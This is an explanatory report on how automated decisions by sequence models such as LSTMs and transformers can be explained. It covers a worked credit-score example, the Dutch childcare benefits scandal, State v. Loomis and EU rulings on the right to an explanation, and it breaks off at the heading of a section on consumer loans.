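# Explaining automated decisions made by sequence models: what is required and how it is done

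## How a sequence model reaches a decision, and why it is hard to follow

An automated decision is a decision about a person that a computer system makes without meaningful human review. For example, a bank's software refuses a loan, or an employer's software rejects a job application before anyone opens it. Laws in Europe, the United States and elsewhere give the affected person some right to learn why. Whoever has to supply the reason must first find out what the system calculated, which is difficult for many current systems even with access to the code and every learned number.

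Much of the difficulty comes from sequence models, whose input is an ordered series such as payments, hospital visits or words. *Your Spending Needs Attention* (Braithwaite, Cavalcanti and colleagues, 2025) describes one that the digital bank Nubank runs. Each transaction enters the model as a short run of symbols: one for money in or out, one for the size of the amount (there are 21 brackets), others for the month, day and weekday, and then the words of the description. The model uses up to 2,048 of these symbols, along with more conventional data such as credit bureau scores, to estimate whether the customer will be 65 days late on a payment six months on. Nubank uses the estimate for credit decisions on over 100 million people. Most such systems turn the estimate into a yes or a no with a simple threshold, which is easy to explain, so the difficulty lies in explaining the estimate.

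### Secret models and models that nobody can follow

People call such systems black boxes, a term with two meanings. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) distinguishes functions that are too complicated for any human to comprehend from functions that are proprietary. Its main example of a proprietary function is COMPAS, a score that US courts use in bail and parole decisions. Outsiders can't inspect the formula because its owner keeps it secret. A model with three rules, using only age and the number of past crimes, predicts rearrest about as well, so there is no strong reason to think that the task needs a model that is hard to follow.

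Publishing a large neural network's parameters and training details does very little to explain its decisions. Nvidia has released the parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) of the language model that *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) describes, along with training data and the training recipe. But nobody can tell from its 550 billion parameters why the model produced a given sentence. Rudin attributes the opacity of deep networks to their being "highly recursive", meaning that each result feeds the next calculation.

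Jenna Burrell's article *How the machine thinks* had already identified another kind of opacity, technical illiteracy. An applicant who has never read a formula may not understand one, even if it is short and public. A clear letter can solve much of that problem. But neither a letter nor disclosure removes the opacity of a large learned model, which the engineers who built it understand little better than the applicant does.

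A lender can respond in two broad ways. The first is to use an interpretable model, which is simple enough for a person to follow its calculation directly. Barredo Arrieta, Díaz-Rodríguez and colleagues (2019), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, describe three levels of this property. At the strictest level, a person could carry out the whole calculation unaided. At the next, every input, parameter and operation makes sense on its own. At the loosest, mathematical analysis can establish how the model will behave. A model's size matters as much as its form, because a person can easily follow a list of five rules but not one of five thousand.

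Or the lender can keep the opaque model and compute a post-hoc explanation, a separate calculation made after training to describe the model. This explanation can match the model's outputs and still misdescribe how it produces them. Rudin again uses COMPAS as the example. The news organization ProPublica fitted a simple linear model to the COMPAS scores, found that the fitted model relied on race, and accused COMPAS of doing the same. But age and criminal history correlate with race in the data, so a model that uses race can reproduce the scores of one that doesn't. COMPAS may depend on race, but the fitted model can't establish whether it does.

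Explanations also differ in how much of the model they cover. "Why did the bank refuse me?" is about one decision, while "How does this model treat missed payments?" is about the whole model, and an answer to either may be useless to someone who asked the other. Arras, Arjona-Medina and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining and Interpreting LSTMs*, divide a single prediction among the inputs that led to it. Hasani, Amini and colleagues (2018), in *Response Characterization for Auditing Cell Dynamics in Long Short-term Memory Networks*, feed each unit of a trained network an artificial signal, such as a sudden step or a sine wave, and record how fast and how strongly the unit responds. An auditor might want a list of fast and slow units, but a refused applicant has no use for one.

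### Recurrent networks and the LSTM

A recurrent network is a neural network that reads a sequence one step at a time and carries a hidden state forward. The hidden state is a list of numbers in which the network stores what it has read so far. At each step a plain recurrent network computes

h_t = tanh(W x_t + U h_(t−1) + b)

Here x_t is the input at step t, such as one month's payment written as numbers, and h_(t−1) is the hidden state from the previous step. W and U are tables of learned weights, and b is a list of learned constants. The function tanh maps each result to a value between −1 and 1. After the last step, another set of weights turns the final hidden state into a score.

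The model keeps nothing else from earlier steps. If the sequence is a year of payments, January's payment can affect December's score only through eleven further updates. This causes a problem in training, because the learning algorithm works backwards from the error in the final score to the weights responsible, and the error signal tends to shrink at each step back. Arras and colleagues write that recent inputs get more of the credit, the first inputs are hidden from the final state, and learning settles on solutions that exploit recent information and neglect the rest.

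Sepp Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber designed long short-term memory, or LSTM, to avoid this problem. It is a recurrent network with a separate store, called the memory cell, and gates that control what the cell keeps, adds and releases. A gate is a learned multiplier, usually between 0 and 1, that sets how much of a signal passes through. In the equations below, σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and ⊙ multiplies two lists entry by entry.

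| Part | Equation | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate | z_t = tanh(W_z x_t + U_z h_(t−1) + b_z) | Proposes new content from the current input and the last hidden state |
| Input gate | i_t = σ(W_i x_t + U_i h_(t−1) + b_i) | Sets how much of the candidate enters the cell |
| Forget gate | f_t = σ(W_f x_t + U_f h_(t−1) + b_f) | Sets how much of the old cell content stays |
| Memory cell | c_t = i_t ⊙ z_t + f_t ⊙ c_(t−1) | Adds the admitted new content to the retained old content |
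| Output gate | o_t = σ(W_o x_t + U_o h_(t−1) + b_o) | Sets how much of the cell shows in this step's output |
| Output | h_t = o_t ⊙ tanh(c_t) | Feeds the score and the gates of the next step |

While the forget gate is at 1 and the input gate is at 0, the cell keeps its content unchanged. When the forget gate is at 0 and the input gate is at 1, the cell replaces its content with the new content. When the output gate is near 0, the cell can hold information that has no effect on the score today but a large effect in six months.

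The effect of a forget gate value between 0 and 1 compounds over time. A gate that stays at 0.9 for twelve months leaves 28 percent of what the cell held at the start, and one that stays at 0.5 leaves about 0.024 percent. The network also computes the gate values from its inputs, so how much of March's information remains in April depends on what arrived in April and, through h_(t−1), on everything before it.

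Even a small sequence model can be hard to follow. An LSTM with 128 memory cells that reads ten numbers a month has 71,168 parameters, which is tiny by current standards. Hasani and colleagues remark that the way gates and memory interact makes such a network's behavior hard to describe analytically, so full access to the parameters does not give a person a formula to inspect.

### Transformers and state-space models

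A transformer uses many layers of attention instead of reading the sequence step by step. In each layer, it computes three lists of numbers for every position, called a query, a key and a value. It compares the position's query with the keys of the other positions (only the earlier ones in models that generate text), turns the matches into weights that add up to 1, and averages the values using those weights. Whether the weights can also serve as an explanation is disputed. *Mamba* (Gu and Dao, 2023) describes attention as both effective and inefficient because it does not compress the past. The model must store the entire context while it generates, and the computation needed for training grows with the square of the sequence length. Transformers are the standard design for language models. Google's model card *Gemma 4 31B*, for example, describes a 12-billion-parameter member of the Gemma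 4 family as a single decoder-only transformer, the kind that generates text one piece at a time. Nubank's credit model has the same general form.

State-space models return to a running state. In outline, they compute h_t = A h_(t−1) + B x_t and output C h_t, with no squashing function between one state and the next. In the early versions, A, B and C were the same at every step, so the model could not pick out some inputs and ignore others. Gu and Dao's Mamba lets the update depend on the current input. They prove that in the simplest setting the update becomes h_t = (1 − g_t) h_(t−1) + g_t x_t, where g_t is a gate between 0 and 1, so the gated recurrent network is a special case. State-space models are now used mainly inside large language models. A fixed-size state limits exact recall, so developers increasingly alternate these and related recurrent layers with full attention, according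 to *Massive Activations in Hybrid Linear Attention Large Language Models* (2026). Jamba, Qwen3.5 and Kimi Linear all do so. Nvidia's models consist mostly of Mamba-2 layers with a few attention layers because, as *NVIDIA Nemotron 3* (2025) explains, a Mamba-2 layer stores only a constant amount while generating. Ai2's *Introducing Olmicro*, dated 30 November 2026, announces small open hybrids with 275 million to 2.7 billion parameters.

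Finance uses a wider mix of models. According to Braithwaite and colleagues, most production credit systems still condense transactions into hand-made summaries and feed those to boosted trees. Recurrent networks remain common among firms that model the raw sequence. Visa's *TREASURE* (2025) compares its transformer with recurrent designs, which it describes as "commonly employed in transaction models". But the newer published systems are transformers. *PRAGMA* (Ostroukhov, Mikhailov and colleagues, 2026) presents a family of them that Revolut trained on banking events for credit scoring, fraud detection and other tasks.

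Models of this last sort often output an embedding, a long list of numbers with no individual meaning, which another model then uses. Wu and Huang (2026) object in *CADENCE* that embeddings are opaque to credit policy. Their transformer, built for the business lender Slope, outputs the probability that a given customer or supplier will pay on each of the next 200 days, and the probability that it will not pay at all. A credit analyst can check those figures against what happens. This is a real but limited gain, because a readable output does not explain how the network derived it from the transactions.

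### The example account

A model with a single number for its hidden state is small enough to work through by hand. Suppose that a lender scores an account from its monthly payment record with the rule

s_t = k_t × s_(t−1) + p_t

The score s starts at 0. The payment term p_t is +1 if the customer paid on time that month and −1 if the customer missed the payment. The factor k_t, the share of the past score that the model keeps, is 0.8 in an ordinary month and 0.2 in a month with a debt settlement on record. The lender approves an application if the score after the last month is at least 0.5.

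The applicant paid on time in the first month, missed the next two payments, and paid on time in the fourth. There was no settlement, so k_t is 0.8 throughout.

| Month | Payment term | Carried over from the past | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +1 | 0.8 × 0 = 0 | 1 |
| 2 | −1 | 0.8 × 1 = 0.8 | −0.2 |
| 3 | −1 | 0.8 × (−0.2) = −0.16 | −1.16 |
| 4 | +1 | 0.8 × (−1.16) = −0.928 | 0.072 |

The final score is 0.072, well short of 0.5, and the lender refuses the application.

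The count of two payments on time and two missed doesn't fully explain the decision, because the order also matters. If the customer had missed the first two payments and made the last two, the scores would have been −1, −1.8, −0.44 and 0.648, and the lender would have approved.

In LSTM terms, s_t is a memory cell whose input gate is fixed at 1 and whose forget gate is k_t. The rule is also the one-number case of a network that Foerster, Gilmer and colleagues (2016) designed for interpretability in *Input Switched Affine Networks*. In their network, each possible input selects its own multiplier and added term, and there is no squashing function. Leaving out that function does not always hurt performance. In predicting the next character of Wikipedia text, their largest network matched an LSTM of equal size (1.58 bits per character against 1.59, lower being better). On a larger and more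 varied collection of text it did clearly worse, with 1.36 bits at best against 1.1. The example account is therefore easier to explain than most models in use would be, but it still shows most of what goes wrong.

### Where the explanation gets stuck

In an old-fashioned scorecard with one column per month, the weight beside "missed payment, month 2" is a small explanation by itself, because it shows how many points that missed payment took off. A recurrent network has no such weight, because it uses the same weights at every step. The 0.8 in the example account applies in all four months, and changing it would change the effect of every payment except the last. An LSTM likewise reuses eight tables of weights and four lists of constants at every step. Reading the parameters therefore shows how the network updates its state in general, but not which month caused this application to be rejected.

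It is also hard to trace how early inputs affect the score. By the fourth month, the first three are represented only by the number −1.16, which doesn't show how much each payment contributed. In the example account, algebra can still separate the contributions because the rule only multiplies and adds. Foerster and colleagues point out that this fails for recurrent networks in general, where the contribution of any stretch of input depends on the hidden state when it begins. This happens because the squashing function, tanh, responds less to the same change when its input is far from 0. Lowering the input from 0 to −1 reduces the output by 0.76, while lowering it from −2 to −3 reduces the output by only 0.03. The same missed payment could therefore matter a great deal for a customer with a neutral history and hardly at all for one whose record was already bad, so its effect can only be measured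 relative to a particular history.

Gates make a decision harder to follow because they multiply signals instead of adding them. If a score is 3 + 2, each part's contribution is obvious, but if it is 0.5 × 4, setting either factor to zero makes the whole score zero, and there is no obviously right way to divide the result between them. Arras and colleagues call these products intrinsically more difficult to handle than sums, and any method for explaining an LSTM has to adopt some convention for them. In the example account, a debt settlement recorded in month 2 would have lowered that month's score from −0.2 to −0.8, but recorded in month 3 instead, it would have raised that month's score from −1.16 to −1.04. The direction differs because a settlement shrinks whatever has carried over from earlier months, good or bad. A letter telling all customers that settlements count against them, or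 that settlements count in their favour, would therefore be wrong for some of them.

Transformers avoid only some of these problems. They too apply the same weights at every position, and attention multiplies values by weights that themselves depend on the input. They do provide a direct path from an early input to a late position, with no chain of hidden states in between, but from the second layer up, the numbers stored at "month 2" already contain information from other months. *Who Asks, Who Answers* (2026) finds that in hybrid models the attention layers do the retrieval, while the recurrent layers help construct the query and so help determine what is retrieved. Someone who inspected only the attention layers would see which earlier inputs the model had used but miss part of the reason why.

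## Deciding whom the explanation is for and what it must let them do

Few people need to follow a model's whole calculation. How much of it an organization has to recover depends on who is asking and what they want to do with the answer. In two well-known cases, one Dutch and one American, people asked for an explanation and got little they could use, though someone could have told them far more. Both systems scored a list of facts, not a sequence.

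### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch government pays parents in advance for part of their childcare costs, up to 96 percent for families on low incomes. From April 2013 to November 2019, the benefits office of the tax administration used a risk model to choose which claims to check by hand. A letter to parliament, the Ministerie van Financiën's *Brief van de Staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2021), describes how it worked. Each month the model gave new and changed claims a score from 0 to 1. The average was 0.05, and over 90 percent of claims scored below 0.2. Staff checked as many of the highest-scoring claims as they had time for. The model was trained on past claims that staff had judged correct or incorrect. It used indicators such as income, the distance between home and childcare, and whether the applicant had Dutch nationality.

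The staff who checked a claim knew neither its score nor why the model had picked it. Parents knew even less, and according to Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021), those who asked which information was wrong or which document was missing often got no answer. Eychenne's *In the Netherlands, a Discriminatory Algorithm has Impoverished Thousands of Families* describes the case of one mother, Leigh-Anne Jansen. In 2014 the tax office asked her and her husband to prove that they had spent the benefit on childcare. They sent the details, and the office asked for more documents without saying which. Then the payments stopped, and the office demanded repayments of €7,000, €9,000 and €5,000.

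A missing signature could be enough for the office to reclaim everything it had paid. If parents it had labelled as fraudsters owed more than €3,000, it assumed intent or gross negligence and refused to let them repay in instalments. Some families lost their homes, and some parents divorced. The scandal harmed tens of thousands of parents and children, and the cabinet resigned over it in January 2021.

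The model caused only part of this harm. Amnesty International does not blame it for all of it, and the Ministerie van Financiën also points to a strict law under which a small mistake could have large consequences. Amnesty writes that payments stopped when the model selected a claim, while the ministry writes that existing payments continued and only a requested increase had to wait. But failing to tell parents which document was missing also did harm, because they could not supply it without knowing what it was.

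It also hid the use of nationality. In July 2017 the tax administration told the Dutch data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, that it did not use nationality to decide whom to check. In April 2019 the director of the benefits office conceded that its earlier statements had been incorrect or incomplete. The authority concluded in *De verwerking van de nationaliteit van aanvragers van kinderopvangtoeslag* that the nationality indicator was unlawful and discriminatory. It fined the finance minister €2.75 million in its *Besluit tot boeteoplegging* (2021) for unlawful processing, which included keeping Dutch citizens' second nationalities on file.

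### State v. Loomis

The American case, the Supreme Court of Wisconsin's *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016), concerns COMPAS, the secret risk score from the previous section. Prosecutors said that Loomis had driven the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it but pleaded guilty to fleeing a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. The report prepared for his sentencing included three COMPAS scores, all high on a scale of one to ten, and a warning that the scores were not meant to decide whether someone goes to prison or for how long. According to the Wisconsin State Public Defender's *SCOW upholds use of COMPAS at sentencing* (2016), the developer had said much the same. The judge nevertheless cited the scores among his reasons for ruling out probation, and sentenced Loomis to a total of six years' confinement and five years' supervision.

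Loomis could read 21 questions and answers about his record, such as the number of earlier arrests (12), and correct any mistakes. He could not learn how the program, COMPAS, weighted the answers, because its maker, Northpointe, treated that as a trade secret. His expert witness testified that even the judge didn't know whether COMPAS was comparing Loomis with people from Wisconsin, New York or California. The state's highest court had turned down Northpointe's offer to file a brief, and when it asked the lawyers how COMPAS works, "few answers were available", Justice Shirley Abrahamson wrote.

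Loomis lost. The trial judge said that he would have imposed the same sentence without the scores, so nobody can show that they added to Loomis's time in prison. But Loomis could not argue that the program gave some factor too much weight or compared him with the wrong people. The Supreme Court of Wisconsin allowed judges to go on considering COMPAS, provided that the score does not determine whether someone goes to prison or for how long, and that the report lists its limitations, including the secrecy. The list warns the judge that information is missing, but the defendant still doesn't get that information. The US Supreme Court declined to hear the case in June 2017 (SCOTUSblog, *Loomis v. Wisconsin*).

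### Turning the complaint into a specification

"Transparency" would have meant something different to each of these people. Jansen needed the name of a document, Loomis needed the weights, and the Dutch regulator needed a true list of indicators. So a specification has to begin with the recipient. In *The Bidirectional Relationship Between XAI and Regulation*, Hummel, Stenberg and colleagues (2026) use a list of five groups: users, developers, affected parties, deployers and regulators. In their hospital example, the user is a clinician deciding who can leave intensive care, and the patient is the affected party. They observe that the EU's AI Act concentrates on the organizations that provide and deploy such systems. A company that designs its explanations only to meet its duties under the Act could easily overlook the patient.

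The specification must also name the properties the explanation needs. *How Should AI Decisions Be Explained?* (Fresz, Dubovitskaya and colleagues, 2024) lists seventeen and derives different requirements from different fields of European law. Four matter most here. An explanation is faithful if it reflects what the model actually computed, and complete if it covers everything that affected the result. It is stable if the same input always gets the same explanation and a slightly different input gets a similar one. It should also be short, which conflicts with completeness. The paper suggests giving each reader the most complex explanation they can still grasp.

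The applicant in the example account, who was refused with a score of 0.072 against a threshold of 0.5, may only want to understand why. One sentence is enough to explain that the missed payments in months 2 and 3 cancelled out nearly all the credit for the on-time payments, which left the score too low. This explanation has to be faithful and short, but it can leave out a lot of detail.

**Recourse.** Suppose the applicant wants a loan next month. One more on-time payment would raise the score to 0.8 × 0.072 + 1 = 1.0576, so the useful advice is to pay and apply again. A counterfactual explanation describes how the input would have had to differ for the decision to change, but the applicant can't always act on it. "You would have got the loan if you had paid in month 3" is true, but nobody can go back and pay on time. With a sequence model, recourse usually means adding events to the record.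 The advice must still hold when the applicant returns, so a lender that changes the model in the meantime should still honour the advice.

**Contestation.** Suppose instead that the applicant did pay in month 3 and the bank recorded it wrongly. With the correct entry the final score is 1.672, and the lender should have approved the loan. An applicant told only to pay next month might never find this out. A person contesting a decision needs the data as recorded, its sources, the rule for approval, and an attribution, which is a set of numbers showing how much each part of the input contributed. Completeness matters more than brevity here. Fresz and colleagues likewise consider counterfactuals insufficient by themselves and recommend adding the importance of each input. They would also like to show the model's confidence, but warn that outsiders could use it to work out whose data trained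 the model. The organization also needs a procedure for objections and someone with the power to reverse the decision.

**Detecting discrimination.** Detecting discrimination requires comparisons across groups, a list of all inputs, and tests for inputs that stand in for nationality or race. One parent's file could not have shown how the nationality indicator affected parents in general. The explanation usually goes to a regulator, a court or an organization acting for many people. The Ministerie van Financiën concedes that the benefits office did not properly examine the model's overall output until late 2019. People without Dutch nationality, single parents and families with incomes under €20,000 were overrepresented among the 1,000 highest-scoring childcare claims. Ruling out discrimination takes much more complete evidence than exposing it, for which one faithful finding can be enough.

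For staff who must check a model's decisions, Fresz and colleagues draw on company law. Germany's Federal Supreme Court held in its 2011 ISION judgment that a director who relies on outside advice must choose an independent and qualified expert, supply all the relevant information, and carefully check whether the advice is plausible. Applied to a model, the duty to check plausibility calls for an explanation of the individual decision that a layperson can follow, with a measure of the model's confidence. The explanation must be faithful to how the model reached the decision, because a plausible but wrong one can make people more inclined to accept whatever the model recommends. The Dutch office gave its staff no explanation, which avoided that danger but left them unable to notice when nationality had helped to select a claim.

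**Audit by a regulator.** An auditor needs the whole model, its data and its test results. For this use, Fresz and colleagues rely on product safety and liability law, where the task is to find defects. The explanation can be long and technical, and it needn't be stable, since an expert can run the method many times. But they doubt that explanations of an opaque model can prove it has no defects, and they prefer an interpretable model where one is adequate. The Dutch case shows that the auditor must also be able to inspect the system without relying on the organization's word. The authority's *Beoordeling Plan van Aanpak* (2026) shows that in February it was still assessing how the tax administration plans to test its selection tools.

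Workers have asked for something between a personal explanation and an audit. Privacy International's *Transparency and explainability for algorithmic decisions at work*, a set of demands from March 2026 aimed mainly at gig-work platforms, calls for a public register of every algorithm that affects how a company manages its workers. Each entry would give the algorithm's purpose, its training data, and the sources and relative importance of its inputs, even if importance is only rated high, medium or low. The document also asks that a person check each decision or be able to review it. The register would also help unions, which need to see a pay formula to bargain over it.

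Most hidden states in sequence models are quantities that nobody can describe in everyday terms. When an algorithm uses such quantities, Privacy International wants the company to admit it, explain how it built and monitors the system, and if necessary publish examples of similar inputs that led to different outputs. This is a sensible fallback for a register, but a worker contesting a dismissal would need more.

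### Whether accuracy can replace explanation

There is a serious case that much of this effort is misplaced. Nobody can inspect how a judge's brain reaches a decision, and the reasons a judge gives may not be the ones that decided the case. The Supreme Court of Wisconsin remarked that courts and prison services had often based decisions about treatment and supervision on intuition or habit. Researchers can at least test a model on thousands of past cases and publish its error rate. Patients take drugs because trials show that they work, sometimes long before anyone knows how. If an opaque model makes fewer mistakes than the alternatives, insisting on an explanation leads to more wrong decisions, and the explanation might not be faithful anyway. Alex London has made an argument of this kind about medicine, and John Zerilli and co-authors have objected to holding machines to a higher standard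 than people.

The argument needs proof of accuracy, which is often missing. When Loomis was sentenced, Wisconsin had not tested COMPAS on its own population. Studies elsewhere disagreed. One in New York found its accuracy satisfactory, while a 2007 review for California found no sound evidence that it predicted reoffending there. A later Californian study found that the general score met the usual standard but the violence score did not. It also matters what a model predicts accurately. The Dutch model was trained largely on claims that the benefits office had itself judged incorrect, so high accuracy might only have meant that it predicted the office's harsh judgments well.

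Models also differ from people in the scale of their mistakes. A model repeats its mistake in every similar case, and running it again doesn't provide an independent second opinion, whereas a judge's bad habit harms the people in one courtroom and the next judge may not share it. People can also repeat a mistake across many cases. After a fraud alert about 120 to 150 people of Ghanaian nationality, Dutch officials investigated all 6,047 applicants of that nationality, according to Amnesty International. Still, repeated mistakes are mainly an argument for audits, because statistics can reveal them without anyone explaining individual decisions.

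The argument for giving each person reasons rests on the right to answer a case made against you. In *Gardner v. Florida* (1977), which the Wisconsin Supreme Court discusses in *State v. Loomis*, a plurality of the US Supreme Court held that a man had been denied due process because his death sentence rested partly on information that he had "no opportunity to deny or explain". A Wisconsin appeals court later applied this to lesser penalties, reasoning that nobody is better placed than the defendant to correct the presentence report. Nobody can tell from a 5 percent error rate whether a particular defendant is in the 5 percent, and the defendant may be the only person who knows that a record is wrong. Loomis lost partly because the Wisconsin Supreme Court thought that seeing his answers and scores gave him enough opportunity to respond. He could correct false facts, but he couldn't challenge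 the tool for giving a fact the wrong weight.

The double standard is also less clear than it looks, because some people must explain their decisions too. Wisconsin judges must give reasons for their sentences, and a higher court can overturn a sentence that lacks them. Gyevnar, Ferguson and Schafer (2023), in *Get Your Act Together*, argue that a machine that replaces a human decision-maker "inherits" any duty to explain. Fresz and colleagues go further, arguing that the law doesn't require equal treatment of people and machines, so it can demand better explanations where machines make them possible.

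Accuracy comes closest to replacing an explanation when the decision-maker and the person affected want the same thing and soon find out whether the prediction was right, as with many medical tests. It is a poor substitute when an organization counts something against a person, as in decisions about sentencing, benefits and credit.

### From purpose to type of explanation

An organization with several of these purposes will usually need several explanations of the same decision.

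| Purpose | Recipient | Type of explanation | Must be | Can give way |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding | Affected person | Main reasons for this decision, in plain words | Faithful, short | Completeness |
| Recourse | Affected person | Future steps that would change the decision | Faithful, feasible, still valid on reapplying | Completeness |
| Contestation | Affected person, adviser and reviewer | Recorded data with sources, attribution, approval rule | Faithful, complete, stable, kept on file | Brevity |
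| Detecting discrimination | Regulator, court or representative body | Comparison of results across groups, list of inputs, tests for stand-ins | Faithful, based on many cases | Brevity |
| Checking by staff | Employee with power to overrule the model | Attribution for this decision, with the model's confidence | Faithful, stable, quick to read | Some completeness |
| Audit | Regulator or independent expert | Interpretable model, or description of the whole model with data and test results | Faithful, documented, open to independent checking | Brevity, plain language |

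## Finding the duty that applies in the European Union and the United Kingdom

The law often determines which explanation an organization must give. A lender in the European Union must check three laws, each of which gives people a right to an explanation under different conditions. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, has applied since 2018. The new Consumer Credit Directive has applied since 20 November 2026. The AI Act, which regulates AI systems according to the risks they pose, is taking effect in stages. The UK kept the GDPR when it left the EU but has since rewritten the part about automated decisions.

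### Is the decision solely automated, with significant effects?

Article 22 of the GDPR concerns decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal effects on a person or affect that person to a similar degree. The regulation's preamble gives as examples the automatic refusal of an online credit application and online recruiting with no human involved. The refusal in the example account would count, as long as no employee considered the application.

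The article gives people a right not to be subject to such decisions. The Court of Justice of the European Union, the EU's highest court, treats this as a ban, so an organization can break the law even if the affected person never objects. An organization may automate the decision only if doing so is necessary for a contract with the person, EU or national law authorizes it, or the person explicitly consents. When it relies on the contract or on consent, it must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their side and contest the decision.

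Article 22 still applies when an employee clicks "confirm" on every refusal. Guidelines that the EU's data protection authorities adopted in 2018 require a reviewer with the authority and competence to change the result. Article 22 may not have covered the Dutch childcare benefits model, because the model only selected which claims staff would check.

Uber's treatment of its drivers was a much clearer case. In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined the company €824,990,000 in a case covering 2018 to 2022. Only Meta has received a larger fine under the GDPR, according to The Next Web's *Uber is fined 825 million euros over automated driver suspensions*. PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* describes how Uber's software tracked driving behaviour and customer ratings. The software automatically suspended drivers flagged for suspected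 fraud or low ratings, and permanently shut out those whose ratings stayed low. Drivers earned nothing through Uber while they were shut out. CNIL, the French regulator, worked on the case with the Dutch authority, and its *Automated decisions* (2026) refers to a "complete absence of human intervention".

The authority found that Uber had broken Article 22 and Article 13, which requires an organization to tell people about automated decisions when it collects their data. The case began with complaints from 171 French drivers and went to the Dutch authority because Uber has its European headquarters in the Netherlands. According to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, Uber has appealed and has stopped the violations. A court could still reduce or cancel the fine.

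Very little of this had to do with opaque models. "Your rating fell below our minimum" is an easy explanation to write, and a better explanation would not have fixed the breach of Article 22, because nobody at Uber reviewed the decisions. A company should therefore check that it is allowed to automate a decision before it spends money explaining it. Recruiters have a particular reason to do this soon, because the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national authorities, has chosen recruitment for its 2027 enforcement action.

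### Does a score count as the decision?

Many lenders buy a score from a credit agency and apply their own threshold to it. The agency can then say that it didn't make the decision, and the lender can say that it doesn't know how the agency calculated the score.

The Court of Justice dealt with this in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency (C-634/21). A lender had refused a loan to an applicant known as OQ after receiving negative information from SCHUFA. When OQ asked SCHUFA for an explanation, it disclosed the score and outlined its method but kept the weights secret. The commentary *Case C-634/21 OQ v Land Hessen* notes that SCHUFA used algorithms to produce the score but did not itself grant or refuse the loan.

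The Court held that producing such a score is itself an automated decision if the recipient "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to make, carry out or end a contract with the person. Otherwise the applicant would be left without an explanation, because the agency would not have to give one and the lender would not be able to.

An agency therefore can't avoid Article 22 by leaving the last step to its customer. The Court did not define "draws strongly" precisely, though. A lender that refuses everyone below a certain score clearly draws strongly on the score. A loan officer who weighs it against payslips and a conversation may not, and the agency often can't tell which kind of customer it has. The ruling is also hard to apply when a supplier sells an embedding, which doesn't rate anyone by itself. The lender's own model turns the embedding into a score, so the lender would most likely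 have to explain the decision, even though only the supplier can interpret the numbers in the embedding.

### What must the explanation say?

Articles 13, 14 and 15(1)(h) of the GDPR all require organizations to provide "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions. Under Articles 13 and 14, an organization must provide it without being asked, whether it collected the data from the person or got it elsewhere. Under Article 15(1)(h), anyone can ask for it, including after a decision to refuse them. The organization normally has a month to reply.

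For years lawyers disagreed about whether this gave people a right to an explanation of the particular decision made about them. The Court of Justice of the European Union settled the point in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone operator had refused a customer, called CK in the judgment, a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria (D&B) found her not creditworthy enough.

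CK complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered D&B to explain. D&B went to court, arguing that trade secrecy exempted it from disclosing more, and lost in 2019. D&B had told CK her score and that it had given certain social and demographic data "equal weighting", but the Austrian court found that this didn't let her understand how the score came about. CK then asked the City of Vienna to enforce the ruling. The city refused, although D&B had disclosed nothing new, so she sued again.

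The Vienna court that heard this second case appointed an expert to work out what D&B had to hand over. The expert listed the personal data behind each factor, the formula, the value CK had received for each factor, and the ranges of data that received the same value. To let CK check this, D&B would also have to supply a list of the scores it had produced with the same rule in the six months before and after hers. CK had good reason to check, because the information D&B had sent her suggested that her credit standing was very good, while according to the assessment used against her, she apparently could not be relied on to pay €10 a month.

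The Vienna court asked the Court of Justice of the European Union whether Article 15(1)(h) required this much. The Court answered that the article gives "a genuine right to an explanation" of how the automated decision works and of its result. The organization must explain "the procedure and principles actually applied" to the person's data, even if they are complex. The explanation must be concise and easy to understand, and the person must be able to tell which of their data the system used. The Court derived these requirements from the right to contest the decision, which a person can't do effectively without knowing the reasons for it.

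The Court of Justice did not adopt the expert's list. In its view, neither a complex formula nor a detailed account of every step is enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. A bank would fail this test if it sent a refused applicant all the parameters of its LSTM, or the value of every gate in every month.

The Court also suggested that the Vienna court could find it sufficiently clear to tell CK how far a change in her data would have led to a different result, which is a counterfactual explanation. In the example account, the lender could tell the applicant that an on-time payment in month 2 would have raised the final score to 1.352, enough for approval. The suggestion is limited, because the Court left the judgment to the Vienna court and spoke only about profiling of this kind. A counterfactual about one missed payment also doesn't show what other data the model used, and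 the Court requires that people be able to understand this. It would be safer to provide the counterfactual with a list of the data and a short description of how the model treats them.

"Actually applied" is the judgment's most demanding phrase for anyone explaining a sequence model. A letter that describes a simple model fitted to an LSTM's outputs may be easy to follow, but the lender didn't apply that simple model to the applicant. The Court didn't discuss post-hoc explanations, so it set no test for how closely they must match the model. But the duty it describes requires explanations to be faithful to the model as well as clear, and a lender that has never tested its explanation method can't show that it has met that duty.

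The Court treated the right to an explanation as separate from the right to see one's personal data and check them for mistakes. The right to see the data comes from the opening words of Article 15(1), so an applicant should ask for both the explanation and the data. CK was also entitled to the credit profile that D&B had sent to the phone company and to an explanation of why it differed from the favourable result she had received. The case then went back to the Vienna court, which had to decide what D&B had to give her in practice.

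### Can the organization keep its method secret?

If D&B believes that the explanation would reveal a trade secret or other people's data, it can ask to withhold it, but it can't decide the matter alone. It must give the material to the data protection authority or the court, which weighs the interests on both sides and decides how much the applicant may see. Austrian law had, as a rule, denied access wherever it would compromise a business secret. *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union's press release on the case, confirms that EU law doesn't allow such a blanket exclusion.

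Eric Loomis would have benefited from this procedure, because a European court would have to examine the disputed material before deciding what to withhold. An applicant may still not receive the full method, but someone independent will have compared the company's account with the system.

### Is it a consumer loan?

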